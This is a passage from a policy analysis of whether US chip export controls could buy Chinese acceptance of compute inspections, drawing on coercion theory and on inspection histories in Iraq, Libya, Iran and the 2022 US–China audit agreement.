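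Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose heavy sanctions at once, because tightening them gradually gives the target time to adapt. American policy on chips has been gradual, with a new rule every year or so and several retreats. Their advice seems to favour the maximum pressure that McGuire recommends, but Chinese companies have already spent four years adapting.

### If punishment comes either way

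Heavier pressure can also backfire. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped the modern theory of threats, explained that "stop or I'll shoot" is a promise as well as a threat. It works only if the listener believes they won't be shot if they stop.

In the 2017 WannaCry attack, for example, hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later, about 300 victims had paid. The threat was believable because the files were already locked, but few victims had reason to think the hackers would unlock them if they paid.

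Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, built a theory on Schelling's point. He first published it in a 2024 article, which the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarises, and then in a book, *The Art of Coercion* (2025). The book starts from the puzzle that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the estimate, although the United States is usually much stronger than its target. Pauly thinks targets often believe the threat but doubt that conceding will spare them. The usual explanation is that they thought the United States was bluffing or that they could bear the pain.

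Steps that make a government's threats more believable tend to make its promises of relief less believable, a problem Pauly calls the *assurance dilemma*. For example, a president who wants to look determined might get Congress to write sanctions into law and then be unable to lift them. He counted the threats and assurances in published American national security strategies since 1987 and found an average of 13 threats for every assurance.

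A target may expect punishment even after meeting one demand, because the other side has others. Pauly argues from the regime's documents that South Africa's leaders refused to give up their secret nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad sanctions against apartheid. To avoid this problem, a government can tie each punishment to one demand and lift it when the target meets that demand.

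American restrictions on Chinese technology also address several concerns at once, including China's military, its treatment of minorities and its companies' trade with Russia. Washington could choose one restriction, such as the ban on a particular class of chip, and promise to lift it for data centres that admitted inspectors, regardless of the two countries' other disputes. Keeping chips out of the AI talks, as the separate-tracks view recommends, would also keep those disputes out, but Washington could then not offer chips in exchange for inspections.

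The target also worries that even if a president agrees to relief, Congress, another department or an ally will keep punishing it. A Chinese company can appear on separate lists kept by the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the Treasury, and the Netherlands decides whether ASML may sell its machines. Pauly proposes that the negotiating government win these others over or shut them out, and let the target see that it has done so.

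The target may also fear that its concession will reveal something that leads to new demands. Pauly's remedy is for the stronger side to share privately what it already knows, so that an honest declaration reveals little more. American officials could show China the smuggling routes they had already found, and China would then lose less by declaring chips that came through them. But this would warn the smugglers and might expose American informants, and China would still have reason to hide anything the Americans had not shown it.

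### The oil embargo of 1941

The closest precedent for chip denial in Pauly's work is probably the American oil embargo on Japan, which he discusses in his book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. Both policies withhold something a large rival needs and cannot easily replace. The United States had supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil. After President Roosevelt cut it off in the summer of 1941, Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions on 28 August. Roosevelt responded with two further conditions. Japan made another offer, and the United States ended the talks. The talks resumed in November, and on the 26th the United States presented ten more demands, eleven days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

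According to Pauly, Japanese leaders had concluded that no concession would bring back the oil and that they would grow weaker the longer they waited. The enormous pressure of the embargo made Japan more dangerous.

Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by a fanatical government. The United States also made a very large demand, that Japan withdraw from China, and Japan might have refused even if it had trusted Roosevelt completely. The Japanese navy could not sail without oil, while China can train models on worse hardware, so China has no comparable reason to attack. The Japanese case is still relevant to chip controls because every new American condition made the previous concessions look pointless.

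### Denial without a demand

By Pape's definitions, the chip controls are a *strategic embargo* rather than economic sanctions. He reserves the term "economic sanctions" for measures that hurt an economy in order to change a government's behaviour. A strategic embargo withholds particular goods to slow the improvement of a rival's armed forces. It has no condition attached, so in Pape's terms it isn't coercive, and it succeeds if the rival falls behind, whatever the rival decides to do.

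American officials have mostly described the chip controls in this way. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an article from a Washington research institute, quotes the official reasoning that China uses the chips for advanced weapons, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. No American rule sets out what China could do to have the controls removed. The H200 licences have conditions, but these apply to exporters and buyers, and a company that met them all would get its chips without ending the controls.

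To use chip controls to pressure China into accepting verification, Washington would have to say which checks it wanted and which chips it would release in return, and it would have to want that trade. Officials who support the controls because they keep China behind would still have that reason to support them after China admitted inspectors, and officials in Beijing can see this.

In 2025 the United States began to trade its export controls, but not for inspections. That spring, after China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, Washington restricted exports of chip-design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics. In June the two governments agreed to lift many of these restrictions, and the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip. CSIS writes that Washington at least implicitly promised to issue no new controls on China. Three months later,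 Washington extended existing controls to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its restricted lists. China responded with much broader rare-earth controls, and both sides soon suspended their new rules for a year.

Chinese officials could conclude from the events of 2025 that the United States will lift controls it has called essential to its security, and that an understanding with it may last only three months. CSIS objects to bargaining over the controls because it makes allies and adversaries doubt what the controls are for. But exchanging chips for inspections requires the United States to be willing to bargain over the controls, so the events of 2025 are mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes for such a deal.

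China obtained relief in June 2025 because it could cut off rare earths, and it could threaten to do so again if Washington got the inspections and then withheld the chips. None of the countries in Pauly's main cases had comparable power over the American economy, so China may have less reason than they did to doubt that relief would follow. But Beijing could also use that power to demand chips without accepting inspections.

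### Promises that outlast a president

A president can loosen the chip controls by changing a regulation, and the next president can tighten them the same way. Congress can also pass a law that neither president wants. In the inequality given earlier, *p* is China's estimate of the chance that access will last. If Beijing thought a promise had a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, it would put the promise's chance of surviving a four-year presidential term at about 66 percent, and two terms at about 43 percent.

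A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and presidents have left treaties too. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which it said Russia had violated. Elizabeth Saunders, who introduced the roundtable on Miller's book, writes that Americans have grown more divided over arms control along party lines since the Cold War. She sees Trump's exit from the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by the other party's president.

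Miller himself argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, that the United States has repeatedly punished countries after they limited their nuclear programmes. Besides Iraq, Libya and Iran, he cites North Korea, which froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement. Washington kept delaying the promised benefits, including an easing of sanctions, and North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium. Although both sides cheated to some extent, the freeze lasted eight years, so even a doubtful promise of relief led to a concession.

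Miller thinks a divided Senate probably won't approve these deals as treaties. He would give Congress a chance to vote down each deal, reasoning that members who have had a say are less likely to undermine it later. Congress had this chance with the Iran deal in 2015, but Trump still withdrew from it in 2018. Miller also proposes delivering relief promptly and putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, which sometimes means lifting sanctions unrelated to weapons.

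Chips suit prompt delivery because a seller can supply them in stages, as in Belfield's scheme. If each small shipment arrived before the inspections given in exchange, neither side would lose much from a broken promise. No administration can strictly bind its successor, but with small exchanges it wouldn't need to promise much at a time.

Pauly agrees that the promise of relief need not be perfect. Governments accept a greater risk of betrayal if the punishment they hope to escape is severe. Iran, for example, signed its nuclear deal four years after Western air power helped overthrow Libya's leader, who had given up his weapons programme. The chip controls are a serious nuisance to an important Chinese industry, but they do not threaten the government's survival, so Beijing has less reason to gamble on an American promise.

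### How far the findings apply to China

In the median case studied by Hufbauer and colleagues, the country imposing sanctions had an economy about 105 times the size of its target's. The American economy is about one and a half times the size of China's. Hufbauer and colleagues found that relative size made surprisingly little difference to the outcome, even among cases where the ratio was 10 or less, but hardly any of their targets were close to China's size. They still warn against expecting as much from sanctions on very large targets that are "strong, stable, hostile, and autocratic". China fits most of that description, although its relations with the United States in late 2026 are friendlier than the last two years of trade disputes would suggest.

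Pauly examines fewer cases in more detail, and his four main ones are all nuclear programmes in countries much weaker than the United States. Archives and recordings show what some of those countries' leaders feared, but neither his theory nor Coe and Vaynman's can draw on such records from Beijing.

The statistical studies also group together very different demands. Some require a single act, such as releasing a prisoner, which a government can't undo if the sanctions stay. China would have to keep admitting inspectors for years, and could stop if the chips stopped coming. Unlike most sanctioned governments, it would therefore have some protection against a broken promise, though it couldn't take back what the inspectors had already seen.

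## How Iraq, Libya and Iran dealt with inspectors under sanctions

Iraq, Libya and Iran each faced heavy sanctions and a demand to open their most secret weapons work to foreign inspectors. All three admitted inspectors, but Iraq and Iran later shut most of them out. Their leaders had to decide whether to open sensitive sites for years in return for relief that another government could take back. China would face much the same decision if it were offered chips in exchange for inspections.

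| | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Libya, 2003–2011 | Iran, 2015–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Give up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and long-range missiles, and prove it | Give up chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and long-range missiles | Limit uranium enrichment and let inspectors follow the uranium and the centrifuges |
| Pressure | Near-total UN embargo, air strikes, then the threat of invasion | UN and US sanctions, and the example of Iraq | UN, US and European sanctions, then air strikes |
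| Relief promised | An end to the ban on oil exports | An end to US sanctions, and normal relations | An end to nuclear-related sanctions |
| Relief delivered | Oil sales to pay for food, medicine and other civilian needs | Most of it within three years | Most of it in 2016, until the US withdrew in 2018 |

### Iraq: disarmament without relief

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, UN Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, would deal with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, would deal with most of the rest. Iraq had been under an almost complete trade embargo since August 1990.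 Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the ban on buying its exports, chiefly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

The inspectors could go anywhere without notice, and they had helicopters, an American U-2 spy plane and cameras inside factories. Iraq obstructed them from the start. In September 1991 its soldiers held about forty inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents on the nuclear programme. That summer Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons with no inspectors present, so it could not later prove they were gone. The inspectors still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and probably disarmed Iraq more thoroughly than the war had.

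Within two months of the resolution, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 President Bill Clinton signed a law that made supporting Saddam's removal American policy. These positions contradicted paragraph 22, because the United States could use its veto in the Security Council to keep the embargo in place even if Iraq disarmed completely.

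Washington had good reason to be suspicious of Iraq. Iraq denied making biological weapons until July 1995, and it admitted much more that August, after Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law who had run Saddam's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. If the UN Security Council had lifted the embargo in spring 1995, as some members wanted, it would have rewarded a government that was still lying to inspectors.

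Iraq came closest to meeting the nuclear part of the disarmament demand. By late 1997 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a bomb, and in 1998 Russia proposed that the Security Council close the nuclear part of the case. The United States opposed this, so Iraq got no sanctions relief for its progress. Because relief depended on meeting the whole demand, Iraq had little reason to finish the rest.

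Iraqi officials also complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and they were partly right. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence agencies had placed their own people and equipment in the UN teams for three years. The agencies had hidden listening devices in the radio system that carried pictures from the inspectors' cameras, and used them to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling the Special Commission. The inspectors ran their own eavesdropping operation to find out how Iraq was hiding documents and equipment. The units that hid this material also protected Saddam, so information about how they worked could also help someone kill him.

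Iraq ended all cooperation in October 1998, reasoning that if the sanctions were going to stay anyway, it could at least be rid of the inspectors. In December the inspectors left, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The defence analyst William Arkin wrote in the Washington Post that about half of the hundred targets belonged to the regime's own security and command, while only 13 had to do with banned weapons. Iraqi officials already had reason to suspect that some of the targets had been identified through the inspections.

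In December 1999 the Council made a more specific offer, to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with a new inspectorate. Iraq refused. By then it needed relief less, since a UN programme let it sell oil to pay for civilian goods and it smuggled out more oil illegally. The Duelfer report, a 2004 account of Iraq's weapons by a team under the CIA adviser Charles Duelfer, put Iraq's illicit income between 1990 and 2003 at about $11 billion.

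### What Saddam was hiding

Duelfer's investigators found that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons in 1991 and had not rebuilt them. They concluded that Saddam wanted above all to end the sanctions and hoped to revive some of the programmes afterwards. He also wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, to keep believing that he might still have chemical weapons. These aims conflicted, because the evidence that would have satisfied the Security Council would also have shown Iran that he had none.

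Saddam said much the same to George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in prison in 2004. He told Piro that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond if he kept the inspectors out. He thought the inspectors would have shown Iran where to do the most damage. Saddam was awaiting trial and had reasons to present himself as a shrewd defender of his country, but his explanation matches what several of his former officials told Duelfer's team.

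In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses captured Iraqi archives to argue that much of what looked like a deliberate bluff was confusion. Iraqi leaders disagreed about how much of their past cheating to admit, because each admission proved they had lied before and raised new questions. Lower-level officials, who feared punishment from their superiors, sometimes kept hiding things after being ordered to cooperate. On this account, Saddam could not have given inspectors a full and credible declaration even when he wanted to.

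The two explanations are compatible, and China could face a version of each problem. Inspectors' findings might reach governments besides the American one, and Beijing would have to consider what Taiwan, Japan or India could do with them. Beijing could also unknowingly make a false declaration if Chinese companies had hidden smuggled chips from it. American officials would probably treat the undeclared chips as proof of bad faith.

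Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 under threat of invasion. They carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stocks of banned weapons. Iraq began to destroy its Al-Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States did not believe the inspectors' findings, which were largely correct, and invaded less than two weeks later. This weakens one argument for the leverage view, that a weaker state would welcome inspection as a way to prove its innocence.

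### Libya: relief in instalments

The UN sanctions on Libya concerned terrorism. In 1992 the Security Council banned arms sales and flights to the country because its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, would not hand over two men accused of the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. Gaddafi surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions the same month. The United States kept its own, older sanctions.

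In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim, in stages tied to sanctions relief. It would pay $4 million when the UN sanctions formally ended, another $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and the last $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. By the time weapons became the main issue, Libya and the United States had experience of trading small steps, though the United States had not yet fulfilled its part of the bargain.

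Secret talks about Libya's weapons began in March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, when Gaddafi's envoys approached British intelligence, which brought in the CIA. In early October the Americans and British had a German ship, the BBC China, diverted to an Italian port, where they found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two weeks later Gaddafi let a team of American and British experts see some of his weapons sites. A second team came in December, and on the 19th Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its long-range missiles.

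Libya disarmed and the United States lifted sanctions in stages, so each side could see what the other had done before it took its next step. In January 2004 an American aircraft took about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents from Libya to Tennessee, and a ship followed in March with about a thousand tonnes more. The IAEA and the international chemical weapons inspectorate checked what remained. The United States lifted its travel ban that February, most trade sanctions in April and almost all the rest in September, and took Libya off the terrorism list in 2006.

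People still disagree about why Gaddafi agreed. The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, and fear probably played some part, given the dates of the first approach and of the experts' visits. But Martin Indyk, who had negotiated with the Libyans for the Clinton administration, wrote in 2004 that in secret talks in 1999, when no invasion was expected, they had offered to give up their chemical weapons. American officials had wanted to settle Lockerbie first. According to Indyk, Gaddafi made the offer because sanctions and bad management had ruined the economy.

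Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock credit both force and diplomacy in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005). They argue that the policy worked once the United States limited its demands to a change in Libya's conduct, dropped the aim of removing Gaddafi, and answered each Libyan step with one of its own.

Gaddafi also had little to lose from exposure. Much of his centrifuge equipment was still in its crates, and he had few engineers who could make it work. China would be opening an industry it means to keep, so Libya is a poor guide to what China would do. Inspectors in Libya also missed several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard gas, which Gaddafi had never declared. The new government found them after he fell.

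The relief did not satisfy Gaddafi for long. According to leaked American cables, in November 2009 Libya held up a flight that was to take its last highly enriched uranium to Russia. Gaddafi's son told the American ambassador that Libya was tired of waiting for the rewards it expected, which included weapons and closer military ties. The uranium sat in its containers under light guard until it left a month later. Washington had kept its specific promises, but the two sides disagreed over benefits that each had described only vaguely.

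In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 agreement had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for packing his nuclear equipment onto a ship and delivering it to the West.

The United States and Britain had never promised to protect Gaddafi from a revolt, and the war came seven years after Libya disarmed. Other governments still took it as a warning against disarming, but it is less clear whether this changed what they did. North Korea had tested two nuclear devices before 2011, so the war did not prompt its weapons program, and Iran signed its own agreement in 2015 despite Libya's example.

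### Iran: the 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal

Iran resembles the Chinese case more than Iraq or Libya does, because the 2015 nuclear agreement let it keep the industry that inspectors monitored. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it, which cut Iran's exports by about half. Washington also softened its long-standing demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. In secret talks in Oman in 2013, its negotiators indicated that they could accept a small enrichment programme.

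An interim agreement followed that November. Iran froze the most worrying parts of its programme and let inspectors into its two main enrichment sites every day. In return it received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in instalments over six months. Either side could have stopped without losing much.

Under the final agreement, inspectors would monitor the whole supply chain, including the output of uranium mills for 25 years and the manufacture of centrifuge parts for 20. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement that lets inspectors ask to visit undeclared sites. If Iran objected to a visit, a commission had to settle the dispute within 24 days. Military sites were the hardest subject, and the IAEA allowed some unusual arrangements. At the Parchin military complex in 2015, for example, Iranian technicians took the samples themselves while the agency monitored.

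Iran got sanctions relief only after it had removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016, and the main sanctions ended the same day. The agency monitored Iran's commitments under the deal from then until 8 May 2019, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In its reports during those years, the agency found that Iran stayed within the limits, except that it slightly exceeded the heavy water limit twice in 2016. Iranian officials complained that European banks were still afraid to do business with Iran, but the country's oil exports roughly doubled.

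Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions, a policy his administration called "maximum pressure". The administration's twelve demands went well beyond the agreement. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade. European governments set up a special payment channel, but it handled only one transaction. In May 2019 the United States ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, and six days later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step.

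Iran stopped observing limits on its nuclear activity before it cut inspectors' access. On 23 February 2021, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended access to its centrifuge workshops. Some of the IAEA's cameras kept recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran held the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. The sanctions stayed in place, and in June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA says it can never reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran built after that.

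Inspectors who count chips as they leave a factory would have the same problem. If China suspended access for a year, the inspectors could return to the plant but would not know how many chips had gone to undeclared buildings in the meantime.

The American withdrawal was partly to blame for Iran's decision to cut inspectors' access. Iran's parliament passed the law that cut access in December 2020, days after assassins killed the country's leading nuclear scientist, an attack for which many Iranians held Israel responsible. Hardliners who had never liked the agreement took advantage of the killing. But the law ordered the cut if sanctions relief did not come by a deadline, and those sanctions would not have been in place without the withdrawal. Iran had kept to the agreement for a year after the United States left it.

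The withdrawal also made a new agreement harder to reach. When the Biden administration tried to restore the old one in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again under the next president. Biden's negotiators replied, correctly, that he could not bind his successor. The talks also failed over other issues, including an IAEA investigation into uranium traces at sites Iran had not declared.

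Some access ended in 2021, but for another four years Iran mostly let inspectors into its declared nuclear plants, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty separately required. According to the IAEA, inspectors were at the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025. By that week Iran had almost 9.9 tonnes of enriched uranium, nearly 50 times the limit in the 2015 agreement. Inspectors could still report this accurately because their remaining access had never been part of the bargain over sanctions.

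### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its obligations to the agency. Israel attacked Iran the next day, while Iran and the United States were holding nuclear talks, and American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

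On 9 September the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi said technical experts would review the approach to each facility, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. Within three weeks Britain, France and Germany had used a clause of the 2015 agreement to restore UN sanctions. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

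In February 2026 Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva to advise on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Iran had now been attacked twice while negotiating over its nuclear programme, so its officials had reason to doubt that even talks would protect them.

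A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum on 18 June that gave the two governments 60 days to reach a final agreement. Vice-President JD Vance had announced the inspectors' return, Daniels reported on 22 June in *Vance says Iran agrees to let nuclear inspectors back into country* (2026). Washington also licensed Iran to sell oil for 60 days. Iranian media denied that anyone had approved access to the sites, according to Ynet's *Iran denies US claim it will open nuclear sites to inspectors* (2026). The following day Iran ruled out visits to the bombed plants. Grossi still expected inspections, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

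The oil licence was a specific benefit that Iran received promptly, but it did not lead Iran to admit inspectors. The licence would expire in two months, while an inspector's report on where the remaining uranium was would be useful for much longer. The talks ended on 17 August without a deal.

In late October Qatar suggested that inspectors return to Iran in exchange for sanctions relief and perhaps the release of frozen funds. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Iran to respond to Qatar offer allowing IAEA inspection*, Iran wanted the United States to end its naval blockade and ease some sanctions before any nuclear discussion, while the Trump administration wanted a nuclear step from the outset. Iran called Qatar's ideas unacceptable. In early November it sent its own nuclear proposal, to be discussed only after Washington had met seven demands, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear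 proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026).

Inspectors, meanwhile, see very little. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, 13 of which were undamaged in the 2025 strikes. Inspectors visited only one site, the Bushehr power station, in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, and the agency cannot say where it is. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit that plant on the morning the bombing began.

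Iran gives two reasons for keeping inspectors out. It told the UN nuclear agency in November that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency keep what it learns confidential. At the board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

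Iran may well be using the threats as an excuse to hide uranium it wants to keep. But if its stated fear is sincere, it would also have good reason to hide the uranium, since anyone who knew where it was could bomb it. Outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone which motive is behind it. Either way, the bombing destroyed much of Iran's enrichment equipment but left the IAEA knowing less about the uranium than it had before the strikes.

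### How much carries over to China

Pressure helped get inspectors into all three countries, contrary to the strongest version of the resistance view, but it was never the only factor. Iraq accepted inspectors after losing one war and again when it faced another. Libya got a series of matched steps and an assurance that the United States no longer wanted to overthrow its government. Iran got sanctions relief in stages and faced a smaller demand. When Washington increased the pressure and demanded more after 2018, Iran allowed inspectors less access.

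Inspectors kept their access longest where the promised sanctions relief was specific and was delivered. Libya cooperated until the 2011 uprising, and Iran kept its extra commitments for a year after the relief stopped. Iraq heard early on that full compliance might earn it nothing, and it never stopped obstructing inspectors. Three cases can't establish a rule, and other differences could explain the pattern. Libya had shipped most of its programme to Tennessee and had little left worth hiding, and Saddam might have cheated whatever he was promised.

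The effect of reversing sanctions relief is clearest in Iran, because the same government dealt with the same inspectors before and after. Once the United States had withdrawn from the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran asked for guarantees that no president could give, and later for sanctions relief in advance. A similar reversal would lower China's estimate of *p*, the chance that access to chips would last. China has not been through such a reversal over inspections, but it was a party to the 2015 agreement and saw the United States withdraw.

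China also differs from Iraq, Libya and Iran in ways that make pressure less likely to work. Its economy is at least forty times the size of Iran's. Iran survived American sanctions after 2018 largely because China bought its oil. China has no comparable outside supplier of advanced chips, but it does have Huawei, and none of the three had a domestic supplier like that. The Security Council ordered Iraq to admit inspectors, but China could veto such an order against itself.

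All three countries had also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear plants. Because of that earlier commitment, Iran still had inspectors in its enrichment halls for seven years after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal. No treaty requires China to let anyone inspect its chips. If an agreement granted access only in exchange for chip sales, China would have no obligation to keep admitting inspectors when the sales stopped.

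The ability to retaliate may matter most. During the 2026 war Iran tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In September it offered to reopen the strait on conditions that included an end to sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Iran says conveyed positions regarding U.S. response to proposed plan through Qatar* (2026). The American reply focused on nuclear questions, and Iran's spokesman said his country's present concern was the strait. Iran was trying to use the strait, rather than inspections, to win sanctions relief. It had not succeeded by late November, but China did something similar in 2025, when it used its control of rare earths to regain some American technology without admitting inspectors.

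## What China did when access was tied to inspections or pledges

Twice in 2022, China had to choose between admitting American inspectors and losing access to American markets or goods. One case concerned company audits and the other concerned visits to buyers of controlled goods. Both times, China admitted inspectors it had been keeping out. In the 1990s, when the United States withheld satellites and asked China to stop selling missiles, China made promises that the United States had no agreed way to check.

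### Audit papers and the threat of delisting

Since 2002, a regulator called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the auditors that companies need in order to sell shares in the United States. Its inspectors read the *work papers*, which record what an auditor checked and found. They work in more than 50 jurisdictions. In 2022 only mainland China and Hong Kong still kept them out, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

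The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes nearly 20 years of failed American attempts to inspect the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. Beijing said the papers were a matter of national security, and in 2009 China's securities regulator issued rules that limited American access to them. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a trial inspection in 2016, which stalled when the Americans judged that they were not seeing enough. Chinese companies kept raising money in New York throughout, so China lost very little by refusing.

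Then Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq exchange, disclosed in 2020 that its staff had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if Chinese authorities prevented the board from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The board first found that China was preventing full inspections in 2021, so the ban could begin in 2024. The Senate had already passed a bill to bring it forward by a year. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, stood to lose their American listings.

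China began making concessions well before the deadline. In March 2022 the board opened three investigations of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong and asked for documents, which the Chinese securities regulator began helping to provide in April. The two sides signed an inspection protocol on 26 August. Three weeks earlier, China had broken off climate talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so a general improvement in relations can't explain the agreement.

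The Congressional Research Service thinks the 2020 law probably prompted China to allow the inspections. Erica Williams, who then chaired the board, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created", in a statement quoted in Deloitte's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022). The timing supports her claim, though a regulator has reason to flatter the legislature that gives it powers. Chinese technology shares had also fallen steeply in early 2022, which probably made Beijing more eager to keep the New York market open to Chinese companies.

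### What the inspectors saw

The board had set three tests for complete access. It had to be able to choose the auditors and audits itself, see the full work papers and keep what it needed, and question anyone who had worked on the audits. To apply these tests, more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong from September to November inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PwC Hong Kong, according to PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). They started with five audits and added three more as they learned about the firms' work. They deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had withheld before, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

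Inspectors found that in seven of the eight audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work, according to The Accountant. If Chinese officials had cleaned up the files beforehand to make the firms look good, they failed to hide these faults.

The two governments described the agreement differently, and neither published the text, reportedly at China's request. The American side described an unfettered right to transfer information. The Chinese side said inspectors would have to work from Hong Kong, and Chinese officials would obtain and hand over the papers and take part in the interviews. For some sensitive information, a "view only" procedure let inspectors read unredacted papers but limited the copies they could take away. In September, the Congressional Research Service warned that China could use these arrangements to slow or steer the work. By December, the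 board reported that Chinese authorities had not withheld or redacted anything and had delivered two large batches of documents on time.

China therefore gave up control over what the Americans saw, but kept control over where they saw it and how the documents travelled. Its officials also knew exactly what the Americans had read. A compute agreement could use much of this arrangement. For example, an inspector might read a data centre's customer list in a closed room and leave with only the totals.

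Beijing also changed its position on whether audit papers were secret. After years of citing national security, the Chinese regulator announced that they "generally do not contain state secrets", as CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) reports. It could say so partly because a company can keep secrets out of the files it gives its auditor. A data centre operator can do the same with some of its records, but it can't withhold the number of chips from an inspector who comes to count them, and that number may be what China most wants to hide.

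### The companies that left

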